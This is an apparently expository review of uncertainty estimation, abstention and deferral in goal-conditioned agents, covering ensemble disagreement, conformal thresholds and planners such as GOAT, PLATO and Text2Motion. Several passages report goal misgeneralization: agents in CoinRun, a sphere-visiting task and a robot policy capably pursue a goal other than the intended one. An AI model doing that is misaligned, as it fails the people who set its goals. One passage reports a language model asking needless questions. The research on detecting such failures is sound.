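# Uncertainty estimation and abstention for unfamiliar goals in goal-conditioned agents

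## Goals outside the training support and the decision to abstain

A goal-conditioned agent is a controller that receives its goal as an input, along with its observations, so that one trained system can serve many goals. The goal may be a position on a map, a photograph of the finished scene or a sentence such as "put the mug on the shelf". Engineers train such agents by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) or by imitation of recorded behavior, and they hope the agents will also behave sensibly on goals that were not in the training. But the agent accepts any goal in the right format. A robot arm that has only handled mugs will still turn a sentence about a scalpel into motor commands. Uncertainty estimation here means giving a goal a score that indicates the risk of failure. Abstention means declining to act on the goal, and deferral means abstaining and passing the decision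 or the controls to a person or a stronger system.

An agent can fail on a goal missing from its training data without the usual checks detecting the problem. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FourRooms, a maze on a 13 by 13 grid, using a world model (a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action). To reach a goal, a planner tries action sequences inside the model and picks one whose predicted end matches the goal. The model was trained on 200,000 transitions, each a start state, an action and the state that followed. Every data-collecting episode stopped when the agent touched the goal, so no transition started from the goal cell. The agent's position, as decoded from the model's internal vectors, was off by about 0.005 cells everywhere else and by 10.5 cells on the goal. No imagined plan could end there, and the planning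 success rate was 0.00, even though every metric computed on the training distribution looked perfect. When the researchers let only the data-collecting policy walk through the goal cell, the success rate rose to 1.00 in every run, and the in-distribution metrics did not change.

That goal was an ordinary cell with familiar cells next to it, but a bookkeeping convention had kept it out of the data.

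### Policies, encoders and support

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a in state s when the goal is g. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and a discount factor γ slightly below 1 shrinks the reward with every step. In a deterministic world, the best achievable value from s is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path from s to g. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away has a value of 0.90 and a goal 100 steps away has a value of 0.37. If no path leads from s to g, the value is 0. Feasibility, meaning whether the agent can reach the goal from its current state, can therefore be defined exactly as a best achievable value above 0, and it depends on both s and g.

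In most goal-conditioned policies, a goal encoder φ first turns the position, image or sentence that specifies the goal into a vector, the goal embedding φ(g), and the policy becomes π(a | s, φ(g)). Park and colleagues build a goal's embedding using its distances from all other states, which improved goal-reaching across 20 simulated tasks. They suggest that a good embedding may also help with goals unlike the training goals. Even if it does, an encoder returns a vector for every input, including inputs it has no basis for encoding. In FourRooms, the vector for the goal cell decoded to a wrong position, and nothing in the vector indicated that it was unreliable.

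The training support is the set of goals, or of state-goal pairs, to which the training data gives non-negligible probability, and an out-of-support goal lies outside it. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fixed dataset as covering state-goal pairs x = (s, g), and notes that value estimates are most reliable in the regions the data covers. A goal can be inside the support while its pairing with the current state is outside. For example, a delivery robot may have driven to the kitchen many times and started from the cellar many times, but never driven from the cellar to the kitchen.

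The term "non-negligible" also hides the gradual decline in training coverage, which makes any line between goals inside and outside the support partly a convention. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that progressively removed whole trajectories from the training set and retrained a planner on the rest. The planner's success score fell from 92.0 to 52.8 on a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, and from 66.0 to 5.6 on a giant maze with a simulated humanoid.

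Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data and shrinks as data arrive, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data does not reduce. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) define the split exactly. A predictor's expected loss on an input equals the loss of the best possible predictor (the aleatoric part) plus the excess over that loss, which they call the regret (the epistemic part). Suppose a worn gripper drops 5% of wine glasses whatever the policy does, and a policy that has never seen a wine glass drops 30%. Then 5 percentage points of the failure rate are aleatoric and 25 are epistemic.

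### Unfamiliar, unreachable or misread

Methods often use a single score to judge whether a new goal is unlike the training goals, whether it is out of reach from the current state, and whether the agent will pursue something other than what the person meant. These problems can occur separately. An agent may reach an unfamiliar goal as intended, and it may misinterpret a familiar goal or be unable to reach it from the current state.

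Distance from the training data seems to be a poor measure of a goal's difficulty. If a wheeled robot trained on targets up to 10 meters east of its dock is given one at 11 meters, a good novelty score (a number that rises as an input resembles the training data less) will be high, but the robot can still reach the target by doing slightly more of what it already does. An experiment in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) is consistent with this. It steered a frozen policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, toward goals that agreed with its training data, went beyond them or contradicted them. Asking the robot to run in reverse hurt every adaptive method tested, and the direction of a goal mattered more than its size alone. The results are estimates from logged data rather than fresh runs, and they cover only one robot.

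A familiar goal can still be unreachable from the agent's current state. For example, a robot may have visited a storeroom a thousand times but be unable to reach it now because the only door is locked. A score computed from the goal embedding φ(g) alone cannot detect this. *DAGR* (2026) points out that the goal encoder in current designs takes no state input, so φ(g) is the same vector wherever the agent is. Any function of φ(g) therefore returns the same value whether the door is open or locked.

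An agent can also fail to reach a goal that is both familiar and reachable. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents on an open 8×8 grid with no walls and with goals drawn uniformly from all cells. Mean success was 0.44, ranging from 0.26 to 0.67 across 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed. In failed attempts, the agent got stuck in another cell or walked in a loop. Dash found an easily computed warning sign, the fraction of a goal's neighboring cells from which the agent's next step enters the goal. If that fraction is zero, the agent can never enter the goal. A fraction of one half or less identified low-success goals with a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.929. Because this check examines the trained policy, it can detect failures that a novelty score would miss on this grid, where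 no goal was rare.

An agent can also fail without appearing hesitant. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a planner that steers by distances in a learned vector space. The planner succeeded on 100% of goals under 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began, at a median of 1.41 times the original distance. The learned distance levels off at long range and eventually starts to fall as the true distance grows, so the planner moves steadily away from the goal.

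Research on goal misgeneralization studies whether an agent will pursue what the person meant. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define it for an agent trained on a reward R and then deployed in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward there because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′. They test whether it acts capably by comparing two explanations of its path: that it came from some reward-seeking agent, or from a mechanism that optimizes nothing. If reward is low and the first explanation fits better, they count the behavior as goal misgeneralization. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as skillfully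 as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would produce the intended behavior. Otherwise, they class the case as a capability failure. They show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed that bot and scored worse than if it had done nothing, although its observations included the penalties it was receiving.

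The failure seen in CoinRun, where training fixes the goal, also occurs when the goal is given as an instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports 381 runs of π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Each run changed a task the policy knew. The robot carried out a familiar behavior instead in 69% of runs and followed the change at least approximately in 27%. In nine probes, the researchers both swapped the objects' places and shifted the target. Each time, the arm adjusted smoothly to the shifted position but went to the object in the old slot instead of the one the instruction named. The paper describes these runs as matching a demonstrated behavior and makes no claim about the mechanism. Shah's stricter condition would require evidence that the policy could do the requested task with little tuning.

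*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that checking feasibility helps when an agent proposes its own intermediate targets, since an estimator can then reject bad proposals. That seems right for targets the agent cannot reach, but it doesn't help in CoinRun, where the agent can reach the end of the level but that is the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict, before deployment, what an agent will pursue based on its training pipeline. It uses over 100 pipelines, each evaluated on more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

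### From a score to a decision

Nearly all safeguards of this type work the same way. A detector computes a score for the goal, or for the state and goal together. The score may come from ensemble disagreement (the spread of predictions among separately trained copies of a model), a density model (which estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution), a feasibility estimator or a novelty measure inside the policy. The agent acts if the score is below a threshold and stops or asks if it is above.

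How early an agent can tell that it should abstain depends on the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of language-model agents, classifies reasons to abstain by how much information the agent needs to recognize them. Some are clear from the request alone, some only once the agent compares the request with its available tools, and some only after it acts and observes the result. A robot can reject "fetch the unicorn" before it moves, but it may not discover that a storeroom is locked until it drives there.

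The threshold for abstaining depends on the losses from failing and from asking. Let p be the probability that the agent fails on this goal, C the loss from a failure and c the loss from asking. The expected loss from acting is p × C, so the agent should ask when p × C > c, or equivalently when p > c / C. If a broken glass takes 50 minutes to clean up and a question takes 2 minutes of a person's time, the agent should ask whenever it puts the chance of breakage above 4%. If the failure takes only 4 minutes to fix, it should ask above 50%. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may refuse to answer, which Paplhám and colleagues take as their starting point.

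The simple rule assumes that the person always succeeds. If the person would fail with probability q, asking reduces the expected loss by only (p − q) × C, which is the amount to compare with c. With the worn gripper, p is 30% and q is 5% for any operator, so only the 25 percentage points of epistemic uncertainty justify asking for help. If everyone would fail at a task half the time, uncertainty is high but there is no reason to defer, though there may be good reason not to attempt the task.

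The abstention rule requires a probability of failure, which most detectors do not provide. A novelty score of 7.3 cannot be weighed against minutes of cleaning until someone measures how often the agent fails at scores near 7.3.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on a goal the agent would have handled correctly, like the target at 11 meters. A missed case is a failure with no prior flag. It is called false confidence when the score indicated a familiar goal but the agent failed or misread it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose two bad goals score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good goals score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad goal scores higher in five of the six pairs,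 so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms when bad goals are rare. If 10 goals in 1,000 are bad, and a detector catches 9 of them while flagging 5% of the rest, it raises about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in six is real. An agent can also ask needless questions without a detector. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked for the value of 6.

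An AUROC also depends on which inputs count as bad. In much of the literature, "bad" means "drawn from a different dataset", which tests only familiarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on a trained classifier fail to measure even that. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other, because it has learned only the features that distinguish those two classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had never needed the features that tell a dog from a cat.

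How well a method detects unfamiliar inputs is also a poor predictor of how well it detects avoidable error. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on a set of images with about fifty human labels each, once by how well they spotted foreign images and once by how well they found inputs with high regret. The two rankings correlated at 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the training set and at 0.04 when they did not. On a dataset of faces and ages, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. These experiments used classifiers and age estimators rather than robots, but an engineer who picks a robot's detector by its novelty AUROC is also using novelty detection as a stand-in for detecting avoidable error.

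### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold with a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a version for outlier detection, which carries over to goals as follows.

1. Collect 99 goals that played no part in training and that the agent handled correctly.
2. Compute the novelty score of each and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
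3. Choose the tolerated rate of false alarms, here 5%.
4. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, rounding up if needed. The result is 95, so the 95th smallest score is the threshold.
5. Flag any new goal whose score is above it.

The 99 sorted scores leave 100 gaps, counting the two ends. If the new goal comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to land in any gap, and five gaps lie above the 95th score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%, whichever score is used and however the goals are distributed. The 1 added to 99 counts the new goal, so with fewer than 19 held-out scores, no threshold can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

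The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases per set, the long-run false alarm rate varies between sets according to a known Beta distribution, and for nine sets in ten it falls between roughly 2% and 9%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 held-out cases for most purposes. The guarantee is also an average over goals, so a household robot could meet it while flagging every request about the balcony, if such requests make up less than 5% of the total.

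More important, the guarantee does not limit how many bad goals get through. A random score would satisfy it and catch only 5% of bad goals. To limit missed cases, an engineer has to set the threshold from failures instead, by collecting 99 goals on which the agent failed and flagging every goal that scores at or above the 5th smallest of their scores. A new failure from the same distribution then falls below the threshold 5% of the time.

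The guarantee depends on that "if." The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that this is milder than requiring independent draws from one distribution, and calls it the key condition behind the guarantee. An out-of-support goal need not meet it, because held-out goals usually come from the same source as the training goals, and by definition that source almost never produces such a goal. The version that bounds false alarms partly relies on this, since a high score is evidence that the new goal does not belong with the others. But its 5% limit then covers only familiar goals. Among unfamiliar goals that the agent would handle well, like the target at 11 meters, the false alarm rate could be as high as 100%. The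 version that bounds missed cases requires future failures to resemble past ones, which is in doubt for unfamiliar goals.

Statisticians have two corrections for milder mismatches. The first weights each held-out case by how much likelier it is under the new conditions than under the old. This works when only the mix of goals changes, say from mostly kitchen goals to mostly bedroom goals, and the held-out set contains some of each. If a goal had probability zero under the old conditions, the ratio is infinite, all the weight falls on the new case, and no finite threshold meets the bound. The second correction, for slowly drifting data, lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that grows with the distance between the old and new distributions, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 99 equally weighted held-out goals and no overlap, the guaranteed coverage falls by 1.98, from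 0.95 to −1.03, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative. An engineer can get a more useful guarantee by collecting held-out goals in new kitchens, with new objects and newly worded requests. The guarantee then extends to goals that are unfamiliar in the same ways as those collected.

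## Disagreement between value functions on unseen goal positions

An offline goal-conditioned agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so it cannot practice goals that the recordings missed. The usual problem statement leaves such goals out. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) defines the aim as a policy that can reach any goal in the dataset, and *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) treats the dataset's support as determining which goals are available for learning. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of goals outside that support. Its method, GOAT, computes ensemble disagreement for each state and goal, so its results help show whether high disagreement is a good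 reason to refuse a goal.

### Goals on the unseen half of a circle

In the simplest test, a point moves on a plane. The state and the goal are both positions, and each action shifts the point by at most 1 unit along each axis. The training trajectories and their goals lie mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie on full circles of radius 10 and 20. The best policy is to head for the goal and stop there. An agent that learns this rule can reach any goal, so the unfamiliar goals at the bottom of the circle are no harder than those at the top.

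Yang and colleagues trained several methods on the same recordings. Behavioral cloning copies the recorded actions. Weighted imitation also copies them but gives more weight to actions that a learned value function rates highly. Pessimistic learning lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, so the agent keeps to recorded behavior. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes such pessimism as the typical remedy for states and actions that the data cover poorly. The weighted and pessimistic methods also relabel goals, treating positions that a trajectory later passed through as if they had been its goals.

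The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. GOAT is a form of weighted imitation built on an earlier method, WGCSL.

| Method | 10 clean trajectories, radius 10 | 10 clean trajectories, radius 20 | 50 noisy trajectories, radius 10 | 50 noisy trajectories, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| WGCSL | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
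| Pessimistic learning (CQL with relabeling) | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

If the test goals are spread evenly around the circle, half of them lie in the upper half. GOAT's success rate of 0.86 at radius 10 then means it reached at least 72% of the goals in the lower half, after training on ten trajectories that mostly stayed out of it. The pessimistic agent's paths stayed in the upper half. Yang and colleagues tried five strengths of pessimism on the clean data, and none raised the agent's success rate above 0.45 at radius 10 or 0.09 at radius 20. The agent did much better with 50 noisy trajectories, which covered more of the plane, so its confinement to the upper half depended on how little of the plane the data covered.

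The researchers then built a benchmark of 26 tasks for a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. Nine tasks are in-distribution, and 17 are out-of-distribution because the training data doesn't cover the goal, the starting position or both. In one group, the recordings only show a box that starts and ends on the right side of a table. The in-distribution task is to push the box from right to right, and the three out-of-distribution tasks are right to left, left to right and left to left. In the left-to-right task, the training data covers the goal but not the starting position, so it doesn't cover the state-goal pair.

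GOAT succeeded on 90.3% of goals in the in-distribution tasks and 67.9% in the out-of-distribution tasks. The pessimistic method succeeded on 68.7% and 46.5%, and behavioral cloning on 59.5% and 21.7%. Pessimism did not always keep the agent from reaching unseen positions. When the task was only to move the gripper to a point on the unseen left side, the pessimistic agent succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for GOAT.

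### The spread of five value networks

GOAT trains N value networks, five by default. Network i estimates Qᵢ(s, a, g), the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π toward goal g. The ensemble's value for a state and goal is the mean of these estimates, and its disagreement is their standard deviation:

V(s, g) = (1/N) Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, π(s, g), g)

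Std(s, g) = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ ( Qᵢ(s, π(s, g), g) − V(s, g) )² ]

The five networks share the same data and policy but start from different random weights. Each learns by making its value for a state match the observed reward plus its own discounted value for the next state. Where the data are dense, many examples push all five networks toward the same value, and the effect of the starting weights fades. For a goal far from any example, training doesn't directly correct the estimate. Each network then extrapolates in a way that depends on its starting weights, so the five estimates diverge.

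Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so a value is roughly minus the number of steps left. (GOAT's reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which makes its values positive.) For a familiar goal, the five networks might return −4.1, −4.0, −4.2, −4.1 and −4.1. Their mean is −4.1, the average squared deviation is 0.004, and the spread is about 0.06. For an unfamiliar goal, they might return −6, −14, −9, −21 and −11, which correspond to estimates of 6 to 21 steps left. The mean is −12.2, the average squared deviation is 26.2, and the spread is about 5.1.

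GOAT uses this number to reweight its training examples, never to refuse a goal. Yang and colleagues bound how far a policy falls short of an expert on new state-goal pairs, and one term in the bound is the distance between the training and test distributions. They prove that if the test distribution is unknown, a uniform training distribution minimizes the worst case of that term. Weighting each example by the reciprocal of its density brings the training distribution closer to uniform, because rare pairs count for more. Density is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so GOAT uses disagreement instead, which is roughly proportional to the reciprocal of density in small worlds where a table can hold every value. The weight rises with disagreement from 0.5 to 1. This step added 4.5 percentage points to success on the out-of-distribution tasks.

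An agent cannot use the bound alone to judge whether a particular unseen goal is safe to attempt. If the training and test distributions do not overlap, the distance term takes its largest value, 2. With a maximum reward of 1 and the researchers' discount factor of 0.98, the bound then allows a shortfall of at least 10,000, although no policy can fall short by more than 50.

Yang and colleagues checked whether disagreement tracks density by placing the point at the center of the plane and computing 1/Std for goals on a 21 by 21 grid. The values were higher near positions that the training trajectories had reached, as the method assumes. They judged this from a map and did not report a correlation. The grid extends only 10 units from the center along each axis, so the check does not cover the goals on the larger circle.

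In a second check, which is more informative about refusal, the researchers ranked 10,000 training examples by the weight that disagreement gave them. Examples with higher weights had larger gaps between the policy's action and the recorded one, which is what a warning signal should show. They also had goals farther from the current state. A fixed threshold on disagreement would therefore tend to flag distant goals more often than near ones, even if the data covered both well.

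The number of networks had little effect on success at familiar goals and some effect at unfamiliar ones. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 networks, success stayed between 90.3% and 90.6% in distribution, and was 64.0%, 66.7%, 67.9% and 65.3% out of distribution. Because the ensemble also supplies the value estimates for weighted imitation, these figures measure how well each ensemble helped to train the policy. They do not measure how well it would detect a bad goal.

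The researchers also replaced disagreement with random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the copying error as a novelty score. This error tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Out-of-distribution success was 66.0% with random network distillation, 67.9% with disagreement, and 62.1% with WGCSL, which uses neither.

### The cost of refusing unfamiliar goals

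GOAT often succeeds on unseen goals, so a safeguard that refuses them would block many goals it could reach. Suppose that a perfect detector of unfamiliarity flags every goal in the 17 out-of-distribution tasks and none in the other nine. Yang and colleagues tested 200 goals per task, so the detector would flag 3,400 of the 5,200 goals. Based on GOAT's success rate, it would have reached about 2,310 of the flagged goals, so 68% of the flags would be false alarms. The detector would also miss about 175 failures on familiar tasks. Its AUROC would be 1 for telling unfamiliar goals from familiar ones but only 0.64 for telling failures from successes, counting ties as half.

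The same flags would be much more useful for a weaker agent. Behavioral cloning failed on 78% of the out-of-distribution goals, so most refusals would have been correct. The better an agent generalizes, the less useful a pure novelty detector is on the same goals.

Whether the agent should refuse also depends on how bad a failure is compared with asking a person. GOAT failed on 32% of the unfamiliar goals, so even if the person always succeeds, asking about all of them is worthwhile only if a question is less than about a third as bad as a failure. GOAT also failed on 9.7% of the familiar goals, so if a question is less than about a tenth as bad as a failure, asking is worthwhile on those too, and a rule based on average failure rates doesn't need the detector. The detector is most useful between these two thresholds.

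GOAT's failure rate varied widely across unfamiliar tasks, which an average does not show. It failed on 1% of goals that required moving the gripper to the left side and on 71% of goals that required sliding a puck-like object to targets farther than any in the data. Both sets of goals are outside the support of the data, so a detector that only checks whether a goal is in the support cannot distinguish them. A useful score would have to rank unfamiliar goals by risk of failure.

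Disagreement between value networks may not be a good indicator that an action is wrong. Five networks could place a goal anywhere from 6 to 21 steps away and still all favor the same first step, which in the point task is toward the goal. GOAT's policy does not use the value networks to choose actions, so disagreement about the distance need not mean that the action is wrong. Separately trained networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

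Some methods build a milder form of refusal into training by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean value, so that the agent avoids actions whose value estimates differ widely between networks. Yang and colleagues tested one of these methods, MSG. When they raised the multiplier from 5 to 7, success on in-distribution tasks rose from 68.5% to 69.9%, but on out-of-distribution tasks it fell from 43.1% to 39.4%.

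### Disagreement on unseen task embeddings

More recent work measures the size of the gap in disagreement and whether it is related to difficulty. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents PLATO, a method for agents that must infer their task. The agent encodes a small batch of transitions from the new task into a 20-dimensional vector, which its policy uses much as a goal-conditioned policy uses a goal embedding. An ensemble of ten networks predicts the next state and the reward, and the disagreement score is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the outputs.

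In one environment, a simulated runner must match a target speed. Training used target speeds from 1.1 to 3.0, and the held-out tasks used speeds below 0.6 or above 3.5. Disagreement averaged 0.00077 on training tasks and 0.0032 on held-out ones, about four times as high. In another environment, where a one-legged hopper moves over ground with varying friction, the averages were 0.000067 and 0.00088, about thirteen times as high. The hopper's goal never changes, so only the runner result concerns something like an unseen goal. These disagreement figures are variances. In standard deviations, which GOAT uses, the gaps would be roughly 2-fold and 3.6-fold.

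Jeong and colleagues offer an explanation for why the gap lasts. A network's prediction for an input can change by at most the distance its weights move, multiplied by a constant for how sensitive the prediction is to the weights. Training moves the weights to remove disagreement on familiar inputs, and removes it on unfamiliar inputs only by accident. If the disagreement at some point in training, measured as a standard deviation, is larger than the most that later weight movement could remove, some must remain at the end. This guarantees only that the disagreement stays above zero, not that it stays large enough to detect. On the hopper, disagreement on training tasks fell by a factor of 7 to 8 during training, while disagreement on held-out tasks never fell below 11.5 times the final level on training tasks.

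The best evidence that disagreement is related to failure comes from a simulated four-legged robot that must walk in a required direction. The 20 training directions covered the rear half of the circle, and the 10 held-out directions pointed forward. Every held-out task had higher disagreement than every training task. The researchers measured a task's difficulty by how far an agent trained without PLATO's additions fell short of an expert. The rank correlation between disagreement and difficulty was 0.55 over all 30 tasks and 0.77 among the 10 held-out ones. The distance of a task's vector from the center of the training vectors had almost no correlation with difficulty (−0.02). On the hopper, the correlations were 0.40 for disagreement and 0.05 for distance. These results are encouraging for a refusal rule, though ten held-out tasks are few.

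Smaller ensembles separated held-out tasks from training tasks about as well as all ten networks did. When the researchers scored tasks with random subsets of the networks, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02 between ten networks and two in each of eight environments. Individual pairs varied more, so an engineer who trains only two networks runs a greater risk of getting a pair that separates the tasks poorly.

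PLATO does not use the score to refuse tasks either. It trains the policy partly on imagined transitions for made-up tasks just outside the support and weights each imagined step by 1/(1 + λu), where u is the disagreement and λ sets how cautious the training is. With λ = 5, the setting for the hopper, the reported average disagreements give weights of 0.9997 on training tasks and 0.996 on held-out ones. Disagreement is thirteen times higher on the held-out tasks, but such a difference can have almost no effect on a decision if the rule that uses it has the wrong scale.

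PLATO does not check uncertainty at test time. In one experiment, a robot arm was trained to reach 20 goal positions and tested on 10 unseen goals just outside the region they covered. It succeeded 53% of the time on the unseen goals, compared with 60% on the training goals. At the corners of the workspace, about 1.9 times as far out as the training region, every method tested succeeded at most 10% of the time, and PLATO's policy still attempted these goals as it did the nearer ones.

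### Practicing the goals that networks dispute

An agent that can still collect data can also use disagreement to choose which goals to practice. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Domingues et al., 2022) proposes a rule called AdaGoal, which picks the goal with the highest estimated error among those that appear reachable within L steps. For large problems, the error estimate is the spread of an ensemble of value networks. The method draws a set of candidate goals at random and picks one with probability proportional to its spread, which makes it match an earlier method called VDS. If the only candidates were the two goals in the worked example, the agent would practice the one with a spread of 5.1 about 99% of the time, whereas a refusal rule based on the same spread would reject that goal.

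On two simulated tasks, pushing an object and picking one up, this rule learned faster than choosing goals uniformly. The advantage was larger when the training goals covered a wider area than the test goals, because uniform sampling then wasted practice on goals outside the test area.

*DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2025) uses disagreement in a similar way when the agent has one distant target. It scores each candidate goal by its mean value from the start, which indicates whether the agent can reach it, plus the ensemble's spread, which indicates whether the goal is still new. It then adds the same two quantities for the route from the candidate to the target. The agent chooses only among goals it has already reached, and in the experiments it learned best when it reached about half of the goals it chose. A 50% failure rate is reasonable for practice in a simulator but too high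 for a robot at work.

AdaGoal also shows why disagreement alone cannot identify unreachable goals. Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that the estimated error should be low both for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it is confident are too hard. If estimates are capped at 50 steps and five networks all output 50 for a goal, their spread is zero. A rule that refuses only high-spread goals would accept this goal. The agent also needs the mean value to distinguish it from a mastered one.

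The theoretical version of AdaGoal uses both, and it ends with something close to a list of goals to accept. It explores until the estimated error is below a tolerance ε for every goal it estimates to be reachable within L steps, then returns those goals with a policy for each. With high probability, the list includes every goal that the best policy reaches within L steps on average and none that takes more than L + ε. The proof for this case assumes a finite number of states and an action that always returns the agent to its start. The number of exploration steps, which an offline agent could not take, grows as L³SA/ε², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a grid of 52 cells with 5 actions, L = 40 and ε = 1/52 (the largest tolerance for which the theorem holds), this worst-case expression comes to about 45 billion steps before constants and logarithmic factors.

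## Rejecting skills that a language model invents for a robot

GOAT and PLATO compute ensemble disagreement but still attempt every goal. Text2Motion, a planner for a robot arm, uses disagreement to reject skills that a language model invents. Lin, Agia and colleagues introduced the planner in *Text2Motion* (2023), and Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), explains how the team set the planner's thresholds.

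A language model turns an instruction such as "move three boxes to the rack" into a sequence of skills for the robot. The library has four skills: Pick, Place, Pull and Push. Each takes objects as arguments and has its own policy, which chooses details such as where to grasp. Pick(box) is therefore a short-range goal for a goal-conditioned policy. The language model can combine any skill with any object, so it sometimes proposes Pick(table), or Place(dish, table) when the dish is not in the gripper.

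### High values for impossible skills

When the planner builds a plan one skill at a time, it scores each proposed skill by multiplying the language model's estimate of how likely the skill is to be the right next step by Q(s, a), a network's estimate of the probability that the skill succeeds from state s with motion details a. The team trained the Q networks on 800,000 simulated attempts per skill, each labeled 1 for success or 0 for failure. On held-out attempts, precision and recall exceeded 95%.

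The training data included failed attempts at sensible skills, such as a bad grasp on a box, but no attempts at Pick(table). The value networks had to extrapolate, and Agia reports that they gave some skills like this high values, which led the planner to select invalid skills. Executing these skills caused control errors or other failures. For example, if the language model gives Pick(table) a score of 0.3 and Pick(hook) a score of 0.4, and the value networks give them 0.95 and 0.6, the products are 0.285 and 0.24, so the planner chooses Pick(table).

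The planner searches for the motion details with the highest values, which makes it more likely to choose ones whose values are falsely high. If 1% of the possible grasps on a table have a falsely high value, one random grasp has only a 1% chance of being one of them, but a search over 500 random grasps has a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

### One threshold per skill

Agia describes the check as follows.

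1. Train eight Q-functions for each skill on the same data.
2. Generate 100,000 queries per skill that are invalid by construction. They need no simulation, because the outcome is known to be failure, and generating them takes less than an hour on one processor.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the eight values for every training query and every invalid query.
4. Group the queries into bins by mean value, and make one histogram of the variances for each set. The variance on invalid queries was about the same in every bin and about ten times the variance on training queries.
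5. Choose a threshold low enough to catch the invalid queries and high enough to leave the training queries alone. The thresholds were 0.10 for Pick, 0.12 for Place, 0.10 for Pull and 0.06 for Push.
6. During planning, reject any skill whose variance reaches its threshold.

The bins matter because the dangerous queries are those with high means. If disagreement were large only where the mean was low, the check would mostly reject skills the planner would not have chosen anyway.

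Since the networks are trained as classifiers, their outputs should lie between 0 and 1. If seven networks output 1 and one outputs 0, the variance is 0.109, which is high enough to reject a Pick, a Pull or a Push, but not a Place. If four networks output 0.9 and four output 0.5, the variance is 0.04, and the skill passes under all four thresholds.

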